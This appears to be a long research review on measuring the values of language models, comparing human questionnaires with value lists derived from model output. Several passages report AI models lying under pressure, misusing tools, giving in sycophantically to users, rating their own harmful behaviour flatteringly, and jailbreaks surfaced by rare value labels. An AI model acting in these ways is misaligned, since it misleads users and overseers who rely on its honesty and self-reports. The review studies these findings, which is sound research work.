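The size of the gap also depends on which answers a model is allowed to give. *Mind the Gap* compared 24 models' stated rankings of 16 values with the rankings implied by their choices in dilemmas. When the researchers forced a choice in both tasks, the correlation between the two rankings for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when they allowed a tie or "it depends" as an answer in the stated-ranking task but still forced a choice in the dilemmas. A forced choice between two values that a model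 treats as equal is nearly random, so removing such choices leaves a more reliable ranking.

When the researchers allowed neutral answers in both tasks, the correlation between stated and revealed values fell to around zero or below for many models. Some models hardly ever took a side in a dilemma, which left too few choices to build a ranking from. The gap between stated and revealed values therefore depends on which answers a model is allowed to give, so a developer should measure it with the answers that the model can give in use. For a chatbot, those nearly always include a neutral answer such as "it depends".

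### People as a standard

Human values don't predict behavior perfectly either. Psychologists usually test the link by comparing people, for instance by checking whether those who value tradition more also follow traditions more often. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* cites a study by Bardi and Schwartz in which valuing tradition was strongly related to matching behaviors, but valuing security only marginally. Many such studies also measure behavior with questionnaires, as *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries* explains. Participants, or their partners or peers, report how often the participant did certain things. Schwartz's money-sharing game is stronger evidence because it recorded actual choices.

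In *Knowing But Not Doing*, ten models and 47 Americans filled in the PVQ-40 and then chose actions in situations taken from Reddit. Each action represented one of Schwartz's ten values. In one situation, a mother learns that her son will meet his father's new partner. The possible actions include insisting on being consulted, proposing a meeting to discuss the parents' agreement and appealing to family traditions. The average correlation between a respondent's PVQ profile and their choices was 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models.

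The difference may be larger than it looks, because people's answers were much noisier. When a situation appeared a second time with its options reordered, people repeated their choice only 69% of the time. Each person also answered only about 110 questions, while most of the models answered all 15,000. Noise lowers a correlation, so people's questionnaires may predict their underlying tendencies considerably better than 0.41 suggests, while correcting for noise would raise the models' figure less.

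The ten models also provide much less evidence than ten people would, because their choices were nearly identical. The correlation between every pair of models was 0.99 to 1.00, whereas correlations between people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. That left almost no differences between models for a questionnaire to predict. The models' average choices also had a correlation of 0.99 with people's average choices. Perhaps models and people mostly picked the most sensible action, whatever value it represented, in which case the choices show little about which value a model puts first. In the example, proposing a meeting is better advice than a reminder about family traditions.

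*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) calculated how likely eight open models were to write each of the replies from Value Portrait, instead of asking them multiple-choice questions. Han and colleagues had tied these replies to values through people's ratings. The profiles from this method had an average rank correlation of 0.31 with the PVQ-40 profiles, ranging from −0.08 for one Qwen 3 model to 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B. By comparison, two versions of the PVQ had a correlation of 0.74 with each other.

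People's PVQ profiles did predict which replies they found closest to their own thoughts, even for participants whose data wasn't used to link replies to values. This supports using the replies to test people, but the links may still not carry over to models. The same doubt applies to Song and colleagues' finding that power ranked higher in all eight models' likely replies than on the PVQ. This is a reason to check against what models actually write whether they give power a low priority, as other findings suggest, but the power labels need checking first.

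Psychologists commonly assume that people's values predict their behavior less well where social norms are strong. *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors* gives the example of empathy, which was more closely linked to values among men than among women, who are expected to show it. A model's profile may likewise predict refusals poorly, because developers train models heavily on which requests to refuse. It is more likely to predict behavior where training leaves more freedom, such as in career advice or the style of a story.

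### What a profile has to beat

A profile can predict a model's behavior without revealing anything particular to that model. Nearly all chatbots help with homework, so correctly predicting that one of them will do so doesn't distinguish it from the others. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) designed a test to address this problem. They measured nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, on nine evaluations of behaviors such as lying under pressure and misusing tools. In one evaluation, a user disputes a correct exam answer, and the researchers record how often the model gives in for each exam subject. They then asked each model to predict its own rates.

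When models predicted their own behavior from a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of only 0.04 with what they actually did. Framing the question as a conflict between the model's stated values raised this to 0.09, and showing the model the exact test items raised it to 0.24. But asking the same model about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well (0.28), and the average behavior of other models was a much better predictor (0.53). Newer models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were not clearly better at predicting themselves. Asking a model about itself mainly made the answers more flattering, with predicted rates of harmful behavior 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general.

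These are predictions of specific behaviors, and a PVQ profile might do better or worse. But a model answering the PVQ is also describing itself, so the same comparison is worth making. Researchers could predict each model's choices from its own profile, then from the average profile of other models. If the average predicts them as well, the model's own profile adds nothing to the prediction. Few of the studies of stated and chosen values include this check.

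Even a ranking that predicts a model's choices very well may not affect how the model carries out tasks. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. Rankings based on some of the choices predicted the others with 94% accuracy. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work was judged best. Other models compared the results without being told which outcome had been promised.

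| First prompt compared with second prompt | Share of comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model prefers; outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort; no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator; "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome; no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could produce better or worse work, since an appeal for effort improved it and a harmful cause made it worse. Offering them an outcome they preferred made no measurable difference. This is arguably how an assistant should behave, because a translation shouldn't get worse when the client supports a less favored charity. But it means a ranking of outcomes is poor evidence of a goal the model pursues in other tasks. Zhou and Ackerman describe similar results from Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had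 mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

Evidence from economic games is mixed. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers to direct questions and used them to predict the final round of each game, where no later moves can complicate the choice. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself earned. Errors about the partner's earnings and the environment varied by game and model.

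A test can also rank models in the wrong order. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compared models' scores on human tests of sexism, racism and morality with their behavior in related tasks. The correlations were weakly positive at best, and some for sexism and racism were strongly negative, so the models that behaved worst could get the best scores. Partly because of problems like this, researchers who want to predict safety have also tried lists of values drawn from models' own output.

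## Value lists built from models' own output

To build a list from models' output, researchers collect model-written text, use a language model to name the values in it, merge near-synonyms and group the remaining names. This adapts the lexical approach, using models' text instead of a dictionary. An assistant's replies may contain values that matter in its work but fall outside theories of human motives. However, language models usually do the naming and much of the grouping, so their tendencies can affect the list at several points.

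### Asking models to name their values

Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024) made an early list of this kind in *Beyond Human Norms*, using a method they named ValueLex. They asked more than 30 models for their values, with prompts such as "If my responses are based on certain values, the terms are as follows". They also varied the temperature and other sampling settings, and counted each combination of model and settings as one respondent, for a total of 525. They then used fixed rules and GPT-4's judgment to reduce the 43,884 words in the answers to 197 value terms.

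Factor analysis then grouped terms that tended to appear in the same answers. A clustering program refined the groups by putting words with similar meanings together, and GPT-4 named the results. The final system has three dimensions, each with two parts:

- Competence covers the model's own ability ("accuracy", "knowledge") and its usefulness to the user ("helpful", "informative").
- Character covers social warmth ("friendliness") and ideals ("altruism", "freedom").
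- Integrity covers professional conduct ("confidentiality", "explainability") and ethics ("justice", "unbiased").

On average, each model appears about 17 times under different settings, so the 525 respondents provide much less evidence than 525 people would.

Asking models directly for their values is a bigger problem. Tulu 2, one of the models, listed "Confidentiality, Competence, Integrity, Objectivity, Respect", which reads like a professional code of conduct. If models learned such lists from company websites, the factor analysis partly shows which words people group together in mission statements. Biedma and colleagues conclude that the models' values, unlike people's, do not inherently conflict, but only asking models to list values was unlikely to reveal conflicts.

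Biedma and colleagues repeated the procedure with models that had only been pretrained. These models produced 564 different terms from only 11,652 words, and the terms formed four dimensions much like Schwartz's broad ones. One early Llama model listed family, happiness, money, health and faith. The researchers take this as a sign that pretrained models absorb human values from their training text, but the models may simply have continued the prompt as a human writer would. In either case, the three dimensions from the first set of models describe the assistant role that developers were training models for in early 2024.

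To score a model on the new dimensions, the researchers had it complete 50 sentences, such as one beginning "My greatest worry is". GPT-4 graded each completion from 0 (conflicts with the dimension) to 6 (supports it). Its grades agreed well with human grades (weighted kappa of 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement). All the models leaned towards competence, and larger models leaned further. But the researchers had adapted the sentences to draw out the dimensions they had already found, so the test could not reveal a value they had missed in the first step.

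### From 1,183 values to five factors

A model's advice may reflect values that don't appear in its answers to direct questions about values. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore worked mostly from ordinary replies. They found no close match among the ValueLex words for three of Schwartz's ten values (achievement, self-direction and hedonism), but found all three in models' advice. They also objected that the way ValueLex words co-occur mostly contradicts Schwartz's circular arrangement of values. This objection is weak because a list made specifically for models need not reproduce the human arrangement.

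Their procedure has five steps:

1. A language model splits replies from several existing collections into short evaluative statements. One collection contains replies to unsafe requests, and another is the word list from ValueLex.
2. A second model, Kaleido, names the values behind each statement. This produced 127,407 labels, 1,183 of them different.
3. A program removes near-duplicates and keeps the more frequent name, leaving 123 "atomic" values.
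4. Thirty-three models each answer 123 advice questions under 21 different prompts, and ValueLlama, the small scoring model described earlier, scores the replies on every atomic value. Each pairing of a model and a prompt counts as one subject, so there are 693.
5. Principal component analysis groups values whose scores rise and fall together.

The researchers kept five factors and dropped about 30 atomic values that did not fit them clearly.

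| Factor | Values most closely tied to it | Number of values | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | 43 | 0.96 |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure | 24 | 0.92 |
| Rule-following | Realism, order, responsibility | 15 | 0.84 |
| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, proactivity | 6 | 0.76 |
| Rationality | Objectivity, reliance on evidence, logic | 4 | 0.72 |

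All five alphas exceed 0.7, a common minimum for reliability, but alpha also rises with the number of values in a factor. If k values have an average correlation of r with one another, and equal variances, then

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The social responsibility factor has 43 values and an alpha of 0.957, which implies an average correlation between values of only 0.34. The rationality factor has four values and an alpha of 0.722, which implies an average correlation of 0.39. The values in the factor with the lowest alpha are therefore at least as closely related as those in the factor with the highest. Social responsibility is also very broad, since it includes honesty, accuracy and work-life balance.

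The weakest part of the design is the set of 21 prompts. Nineteen told the model to desire one of Schwartz's nineteen values, using the wording of Rozen and colleagues' value anchors. Another was about animal welfare, and only "You are a helpful assistant" named no value. So 627 of the 693 subjects were models following an instruction based on Schwartz's theory.

A model prompted to prioritize an exciting life will probably recommend adventure and boldness more and safety less, and this pattern alone could produce a risk-taking factor. Scores on that factor correlate at 0.58 with Schwartz's stimulation and at −0.78 with security. The data therefore can't show how ordinary assistants differ from one another. Without the value prompts, the study would have only 33 subjects for 123 values, far too few for a stable analysis.

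ValueLlama scored the same replies on every value, so its learned associations may have created some of the correlations, as they may have in the earlier comparison with questionnaires. The filter also left in some near-synonyms, including "timeliness" and "punctuality", and "legality" and "law-abiding behavior", all of which ended up under rule-following. As in the lexical approach, having several names for one idea can strengthen a factor or even create one.

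### The comparison with Schwartz's values

Ye and colleagues compared their factors with Schwartz's ten values and with his four broad ones. The table gives the main results. The last two rows come from an experiment in which they trained a model towards a target profile. For Schwartz's system, that experiment used only the ten values.

| Test | Five factors | Schwartz, four values | Schwartz, ten values |
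|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative fit index (higher is better) | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| RMSEA (lower is better) | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Safety prediction | 87% ± 9 | 81% ± 15 | 74% ± 16 |
| Helpfulness after training | 2.16 | – | 2.13 |
| Harmlessness after training | −1.26 | – | −1.40 |

The comparative fit index (CFI), which comes from confirmatory factor analysis, compares a proposed grouping with a baseline in which no two values correlate:

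CFI = 1 − (misfit of the grouping) / (misfit of the baseline)

An index of 0.68 means that the five factors remove 68% of the baseline's misfit, while Schwartz's ten values remove 23%. The difference is large, but psychologists usually look for an index of at least 0.90. RMSEA measures the misfit remaining per degree of freedom and should usually be below about 0.08. The five factors have a slightly worse RMSEA than either version of Schwartz's theory. By ordinary standards, none of the three groupings fits the data.

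The test also favored the five factors, because the variables were the atomic values from Ye and colleagues' own list. An embedding model assigned each of these to the Schwartz value with the most similar meaning, even if none matched well. The researchers had also dropped atomic values that did not suit their factors. They guarded against overfitting by building the factors on half of the data and testing them on the other half. But both halves probably contain the same models and prompts, so the test provides little evidence about new models. A fairer comparison would use values that neither side had chosen.

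The safety result, again based on predicting which of two models is safer on SALAD-Bench, is also less decisive than it looks from the averages alone. The list made from models' output averaged 87% accuracy, well above the 74% for Schwartz's ten values, but the spreads overlap, and Schwartz's four broad values reached 81%. Hofstede's dimensions of national culture reached 85.6% with ValueLlama's scores in 2024, so good prediction doesn't require a list made from models' output. Schwartz's ten values may do worse partly because a prediction rule with ten weights overfits a small set of models more easily than one with four or five.

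In the training experiment, using the five factors slightly improved harmlessness and left helpfulness almost unchanged. The researchers give no margin of error for either result, so the harmlessness gain is weak evidence until it is replicated.

To check consistency, the researchers gave seventeen models two very different sets of prompts. The correlation between each model's two profiles averaged 0.87, which is encouraging, but each correlation is based on only five scores, and one Mistral model's was only 0.19. To check coverage, the researchers used a model to label 512 real conversations and found an average of 47.6 of their 123 values in each one. The labeling model probably assigned too many, since a typical chat is unlikely to express almost 48 values. Schwartz's ten values covered 93% of the same conversations.

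### Values in 308,210 conversations

Test prompts may not resemble what people ask a chatbot. Huang and colleagues started their study of Claude with 700,000 conversations from one week of February 2025, 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A smaller Claude model sorted them by how much judgment the reply required. Naming the capital of France requires almost none, while advising someone on a career change requires a lot. The researchers kept the 308,210 conversations (44%) that required significant judgment.

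Claude 3.5 Sonnet then named the values in each conversation, using one to four words per value. It found four per conversation on average and 3,307 different ones in total. The researchers published labels for a few public conversations. In one, a user asks for shorter product titles, and the labels are helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence, so doing a routine task well can count as expressing several values.

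Helpfulness was the most common value, appearing in 23.4% of conversations, followed by professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Claude presumably tries to help in nearly all conversations, so the 23.4% probably shows how often helpfulness was prominent enough for the labeling model to record it. The human reviewers also had difficulty deciding when ordinary helpfulness should count. Huang and colleagues reasonably kept such values because they make up much of what Claude expresses, but a labeling model with a different threshold would produce a different ranking.

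A program converted the value names into embeddings and grouped names with similar meanings, first into 266 groups, then 26, then five. A language model named each group, and the researchers rewrote unclear names.

| Top group | What it covers | Share of all value labels |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | Quality, efficiency, getting things done | 31.4% |
| Epistemic | Rigor, logic, sound knowledge | 22.2% |
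| Social | Respect, community, relationships | 21.4% |
| Protective | Safety, ethics, preventing harm | 13.9% |
| Personal | Growth, authenticity, wellbeing | 11.1% |

Huang and colleagues chose in advance to have five top groups. Their formula shrinks the list by the same proportion at each step, so going from 3,307 values to five groups means keeping about 11.5% each time. Because the researchers set the number of groups, it is not evidence of how many kinds of value Claude expresses. Each group's share would also have been different if they had chosen four groups or eight.

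The epistemic share also depends on which conversations were included. The filter removed most factual questions, where accuracy may be the main concern, so the share describes conversations that call for judgment rather than everything Claude does.

The strongest part of the study is its evidence on context. "Healthy boundaries" was especially common in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. When Claude supported a user's values, it expressed one of the same values in 20.1% of cases, compared with 1.2% when it strongly resisted them. Rare labels such as "dominance" and "amorality" also led the researchers to possible jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), which a questionnaire could not have found. But because the values Claude expresses vary with context, a value's overall frequency depends heavily on what users asked in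 the week studied.

### How accurate the labels are

Six reviewers checked the value labels Claude had produced for 80 conversations and judged them accurate in 98.8% of cases. Accepting a reasonable label is easier than coming up with the same one independently, and Huang and colleagues did not measure whether the reviewers agreed with one another. They also note that an accurate label may not describe one of Claude's own values. If Claude writes a prayer at a user's request, the text expresses religious devotion, but it is debatable whether to count this as Claude's value.

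*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) used the same labeling prompt with a small Mistral model and tested the labels more strictly. Three annotators saw each reply with four value names, one of which was Mistral's label, and picked any they thought the reply expressed. On average, at least one annotator picked Mistral's label 77% of the time. The figure was 99% for violence but 38% for empathy, which the researchers think people overlook because they expect it from every chatbot.

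Part of the drop from 98.8% to 77% must come from the stricter test, and part from using a weaker model. The variation in accuracy between values matters more for anyone building a profile. If a model labels violence reliably but often labels empathy where people do not, empathy will look too common relative to violence, and collecting more conversations won't correct this.

### Four axes and 15% of the variation

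Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) merged the 3,307 values by hand into 339, because thousands of values are too many to compare one by one. A Claude model then marked each of the 339 as present or absent in 309,815 new conversations that involved subjective tasks. The conversations were divided equally among three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai.

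The researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed, which addresses a major weakness of the earlier frequencies. They then looked for the axes along which the remaining differences between conversations were largest, and kept four:

- Deference or caution: accommodating the user, or guarding against harm.
- Warmth or rigor: encouragement, or accuracy and precision.
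- Depth or brevity: explaining at length, or doing only what the user asked.
- Candor or execution: openness about uncertainty, or a polished and confident result.

Together, the four axes capture 15% of the variation. That is 15% of what remains after the adjustments, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. If all 339 values varied equally and independently, any four axes would capture 4/339, or about 1.2%, so 15% is good evidence that some values tend to occur together. But the other 85% lies outside these axes, so two conversations with the same position on all four can still differ in most of their values. Some of that 85% is probably labeling error, though nobody knows how much.

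Some axes pair values that are not opposites. According to The Decoder, more warmth tended to come with less rigor, but depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candor and execution. A score near the middle may therefore mean that a reply showed both values or neither.

The differences between models are small. The largest departure from the average of all conversations is Opus 4.7's, at 0.24 standard deviations towards caution. Sonnet 4.6 is 0.14 standard deviations towards deference, so the two models are 0.38 apart. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models did not differ. Differences between the three models explain only about 3% of the variation along this axis.

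With more than 100,000 conversations per model, even these small gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. They may matter to someone who uses a model every day, but they barely help predict a single reply. Anthropic notes that the profiles match descriptions from its staff and users, who find Sonnet 4.6 warm and say Opus 4.7 tends to hedge. This supports the method somewhat, although staff impressions are not an independent test.

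Sonnet 4.6 did the labeling and was also one of the three models being compared. If it recognizes warmth more readily in its own style, its warmth score will be too high. The researchers checked for bias between languages by having 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but this doesn't test whether the labeling model favors its own replies.

The researchers also couldn't fully rule out a language bias in the labeling. Claude's replies showed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigor in English and Russian. This difference may be real, so a user who asks about a business plan in Hindi may get a more encouraging answer than one who asks in Russian. But the labeling model may also mistake ordinary Hindi politeness for warmth.

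### Whether values with similar meanings change together

Grouping values by the meaning of their names makes a long list easier to browse, but the groups may not correspond to anything in a model's behavior. If "honesty" and "transparency" are related in behavior as well as in meaning, training a model to be more honest should also make it more transparent.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues tested this in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (October 2026). They took 66 values from Claude's constitution and trained models on 49 of them, one value at a time. They used four base models from the Olmo and Qwen families and two training methods. One method used pairs of replies in which one reply followed the value more closely, and the other used examples that followed the value.

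They then tested each trained model on all 66 values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values called for different actions. Let a be how strongly the original model's actions support a value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a′ the same figure after training on another value. The transfer score G is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if support rises, and G = (a′ − a) / a if it falls

If support rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the training has closed half of the remaining gap, so G is 0.5. If support falls from 0.6 to 0.3, G is −0.5.

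The researchers used several measures of similarity between values to predict these scores. Similarity between the written descriptions barely predicted them, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Comparing examples of replies that followed or violated each value worked much better, even with the same embedding model. The best measures used the models' internal activity on such examples and reached 0.45. Similarity is the same in both directions, but training on one value may affect a second more than training on the second affects the first, so no measure of this kind could score above about 0.89.

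Meaning may matter more than the 0.05 suggests, because the researchers had removed duplicates from the 66 values, leaving few close synonyms. Training on "honesty" would surely affect "truthfulness", for example. But among values with clearly different names, a developer can predict almost nothing about what training will change from how similar the descriptions are. Even 0.45 is only moderate, and outsiders can't calculate the internal measures for a closed model such as Claude.

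Liu and colleagues also tested complete groupings. They used a program to sort the 266 groups from the 2025 Claude study into four clusters (attunement, rigor, stewardship and integrity) based on the internal activity of an Olmo model. They then compared several groupings with random ones of the same sizes, measuring how well each put together values whose training had similar effects. Their grouping beat the random average by 2.61 standard deviations. LitmusValues, a set of 16 categories based partly on theories of human values, beat it by 1.62, and the Claude study's taxonomy beat it by 0.95.

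The comparison is somewhat unfair to Huang and colleagues, who wanted to organize the values Claude expressed, not predict the effects of training. But it does show a limit on how their groups can be used. If a developer finds that a model scores low on protective values and trains it on "child safety", the taxonomy gives little reason to expect "privacy" to improve as well. The group's score could even stay the same while one value in it rises and another falls, so researchers should report the narrower values too.

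Arora and colleagues studied 15 values in eight models. Training a model to express one value often increased its expression of related values, and sometimes of contrasting ones too. All 15 kinds of training also made the models' language more humanlike, validating and sycophantic, which no one would expect from a list that groups values by meaning.

### The same method with human dilemmas

Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, applied Huang and colleagues' clustering method to text written by people. They used 5,728 two-option dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums. In one dilemma, a woman is deciding whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. GPT-4o named one main value behind each option, such as fulfillment for moving and stability for staying.

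This produced 2,288 values, which the program grouped into 175, then 33, then four. The top four groups are exploration and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection. They closely resemble Schwartz's four broad values, but the researchers chose the number four and edited the groups' names, so the resemblance is weaker evidence for Schwartz's theory than it may seem.

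The human checks were more thorough than those in the Claude study. Two annotators reviewed 800 value labels, and both accepted 92% of them. They also sorted 458 of the values into the four groups independently of the program. They agreed on 423, and the program's grouping matched theirs in 96.7% of those cases. This shows that the groups make sense to readers, but not that the values in a group affect a model's behavior in similar ways.

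Chen and colleagues then had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between the options. All three chose benevolence and connection least often, and 92.5% of the choices stayed the same when the order of the options changed. This result, which appears to contradict the high rank of benevolence in other formats, describes advice on troubled relationships better than it describes how models rank benevolence in general. People often write to a friendship forum because a friendship is going badly. The option labeled "commitment" may then mean putting up with mistreatment, and advice to leave may still be benevolent toward the person asking.

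### What the lists inherit

Each list depends on where its text came from, which model named the values and how many groups the researchers wanted.

| Source of the text | Model that named the values | Values before grouping | Top-level result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models' answers about their own values | The models themselves, with GPT-4 as a filter | 197 | Competence, character, integrity |
| Models' replies from existing collections | Mainly Kaleido | 123 | Social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence, rationality |
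| Claude conversations | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3,307 | Practical, epistemic, social, protective, personal |
| Reddit dilemmas | GPT-4o | 2,288 | Growth, security, achievement, benevolence |

The last two rows are the most informative to compare because both studies grouped their values in nearly the same way. The values from Claude's conversations formed large practical and epistemic groups, while those from the Reddit dilemmas formed four groups close to Schwartz's. The kind of text probably explains much of this difference, since people ask Claude for help with work and ask Reddit what to do about their friends. But the studies also used different models to name the values and gave them different instructions, with GPT-4o naming exactly one value per option. Researchers could separate these causes by having both models label both sets of text under the same instructions.

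The same experiment would show how much a developer's training shapes the lists. Claude learned from documents that stress helpfulness, honesty and avoiding harm, so it may identify these values in a reply more readily than another model would. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but add that Claude may better understand the principles behind its own replies. Both could be true, in which case a second labeling model would help more than a larger sample.

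Researchers who cluster value names must also choose the number of groups, because the clustering program will return as many as they request. Liu and colleagues' results suggest comparing groupings by how well they predict something, such as the effects of training, before choosing one. The best grouping may depend on the purpose, since a developer choosing training data and a user choosing an assistant need to predict different things.

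A list taken from models' output also stops reflecting changes in that output once researchers reuse it. In Anthropic's 2026 study, the labeling model could mark only the 339 values that came from conversations in February 2025. If the newer models had begun to express a value that was not on the list, the study would have missed it or counted it under a similar name, as a questionnaire would. Liu and colleagues likewise treated the 266 groups as a fixed set when they built their own taxonomy. Researchers could measure how quickly such a list becomes outdated by repeating the open-ended labeling on a sample of new conversations and counting the values missing from the old list.

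## Which values the lists leave out

A finished profile does not show which values the inventory omits, so researchers have to use material from outside the list to find them. Psychologists have done this several times with lists of human values.

### How psychologists found gaps

The simplest way to find what a list omits is to ask people what they value and compare their answers with the list. Valerie Braithwaite and Henry Law did this in 1985 with Rokeach's 36 values. The list covered most of what their Australian interviewees mentioned, but it lacked physical well-being and individual rights such as privacy.

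Researchers found other gaps when they started from a different culture. In the 1980s Michael Bond, a psychologist in Hong Kong, asked Chinese scholars which values mattered most to Chinese people and turned their answers into a 40-item questionnaire. Responses from students in 22 countries yielded four dimensions. Three resembled dimensions that Hofstede had already found, but the fourth, which concerned persistence and thrift, did not. Hofstede added it to his own system as long-term orientation. Westerners had written the questions in his IBM survey, and reanalyzing the answers would not have produced this dimension.

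Unusual scores from one group on every dimension can also suggest that a list leaves out a value. Haidt and colleagues found that American libertarians endorsed all five moral foundations weakly, so they wrote new items about liberty, which libertarians did care about. The problem with fairness was that people who agree it matters can disagree about whether it means paying everyone the same or paying by results. A 2023 revision of the questionnaire therefore measures equality and proportionality separately. It has no liberty scale, so a value may stay off the list even after researchers have identified it as missing.

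Schwartz also let local researchers add values, but he set a stricter standard. A candidate had to form its own region on his maps, and spirituality did not. He left out happiness because people become happy by attaining whatever they value, so researchers would learn little about a person's priorities from a high rating for happiness.

Nearly everyone wants happiness, so leaving it out of a list of values may do little harm to a comparison between people. But it would be an odd omission from a description of what people care about. Similarly, if all chatbots value accuracy equally, a list without it can still be used to rank them on other values, but not to describe any of them well.

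### Whether Schwartz's list is exhaustive

Lee chose Schwartz's ten values for the forced-choice study partly because they offer "exhaustive coverage of motivational types". No test can show that the list is exhaustive, but the claim is defensible if it refers only to motives. Truthfulness may be absent because it isn't a separate motive. People tell the truth out of concern for others, respect for rules or a wish to look competent, and the list covers all of these.

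That defense works better for people than for models. A reader can see that a model's reply states facts carefully, but not what motivated that care, or whether anything did. If researchers can only observe expressed values, they need a category for accuracy itself.

In addition to the ten values, Lee's own study used two lists written for the purpose, and most of its choices were between items from these. One list has ten kinds of evidence, from systematic reviews to popular consensus, and the other has ten kinds of source, from United Nations agencies to anonymous forums. The models broadly favored institutional sources but differed on evidence, with some favoring scientific studies and others favoring recognizable patterns or personal experience. That difference matters to someone who asks a chatbot about a food supplement, but a Schwartz profile doesn't show it. Lee treats preferences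 about evidence as a separate layer from values, but if a value is a standard that guides judgments across situations, then a preference for controlled experiments over anecdotes is surely a value too.

The best evidence that the human lists are relevant to models comes from Huang and colleagues, who found an apparent equivalent for every Schwartz and Rokeach value among those that Claude expressed. The test was easy to pass, though, because almost any value has a rough match among 3,307 names. For example, one of the matches given for stimulation is "intellectual curiosity and exploration", even though Schwartz counts curiosity under self-direction.

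Huang and colleagues also report that few of the human frameworks they examined included epistemic or analytical values such as "logical coherence". The next table shows where several values appear.

| Value | Rokeach's 36 values | Schwartz's nineteen values | Lists from models' output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth and reasoning | "Honest", "logical" and "intellectual", one item each | No value of its own | "Epistemic" group in the Claude study |
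| Good service | "Helpful", "capable" | Divided between benevolence and achievement | "Practical" group in the Claude study |
| Avoiding harm | No item of its own | Mostly within conformity, benevolence and universalism | "Protective" group in the Claude study |
| Accepting human oversight | "Obedient" is the nearest | Conformity to rules is the nearest | "Human agency" is the nearest |
| Self-preservation | No item of its own | Part of personal security | One name among the 3,302 in the stress-testing data |
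| Religion and spirituality | "Salvation" | Part of tradition | "Spiritual fulfillment", within the "personal" group |

Rokeach's list covers truth better than Schwartz's, even though Schwartz's theory came later and has far more evidence behind it. A more rigorous list can still be a worse fit for language models, because they are a new kind of respondent.

### Truth and reasoning

Four of the ten values that Claude expressed most often in early 2025 concern truth or clear thinking: transparency, clarity (16.6% of conversations), analytical rigor (5.5%) and accuracy (5.3%). The nearest matches in the lists based on Schwartz's theory are Kiesel and colleagues' objectivity category and a single honesty item under benevolence in the older survey.

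People cite accuracy as a reason too. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, recruited more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore and built a dataset called Re³Culture from their answers. Participants picked a question they thought revealed something about their culture, ranked the values that guided their judgment, and wrote a reply. A participant from Singapore and one from China both thought media companies should be held responsible for misinformation. The Chinese participant ranked public safety and social order first, which fits Schwartz's security value well. The Singaporean gave only one value, sharing only accurate and verified information, which doesn't clearly match any of Schwartz's ten.

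The menu of values for these questions came from a list of 396 short principles that Yao and colleagues had distilled from models' reasoning, with and without an assigned culture. Maintaining social harmony and stability was the most frequent, with 27,996 mentions. Honesty appears to rank well behind because the list divides it among at least five principles, including communicating openly and being honest while staying tactful. Together, those five have 30,277 mentions. This doesn't put honesty first, since the list also contains other principles related to harmony, but it does show that models bring up honesty constantly when they reason about everyday dilemmas. It also shows that splitting a value in a very long list can obscure it, as can merging it with others in a short list.

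### Helpfulness and other service values

Schwartz's benevolence includes being helpful to family and friends, but a chatbot has users instead. To adapt Schwartz's values to AI agents, *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) redefines benevolence as enhancing the welfare of the agent's end-users, and universalism as concern for everyone else. These definitions make sense, but a benevolence score based on them measures something like customer service, and nobody has shown that it behaves like the human value.

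Much of what an assistant does well is not a form of benevolence. Thoroughness appeared in 14.3% of the Claude conversations, efficiency in 6.6% and technical excellence in 6.1%. A researcher restricted to Schwartz's list would probably count all three as achievement, which would make careful work, such as checking a spreadsheet, look like ambition.

Thoroughness and efficiency compete, and a profile should record where models trade them off differently. A model that answers a simple question with six paragraphs has favored thoroughness over efficiency, and users notice. Values such as clarity are partly marks of competent work, which is a reason not to read much into the raw frequency of helpfulness.

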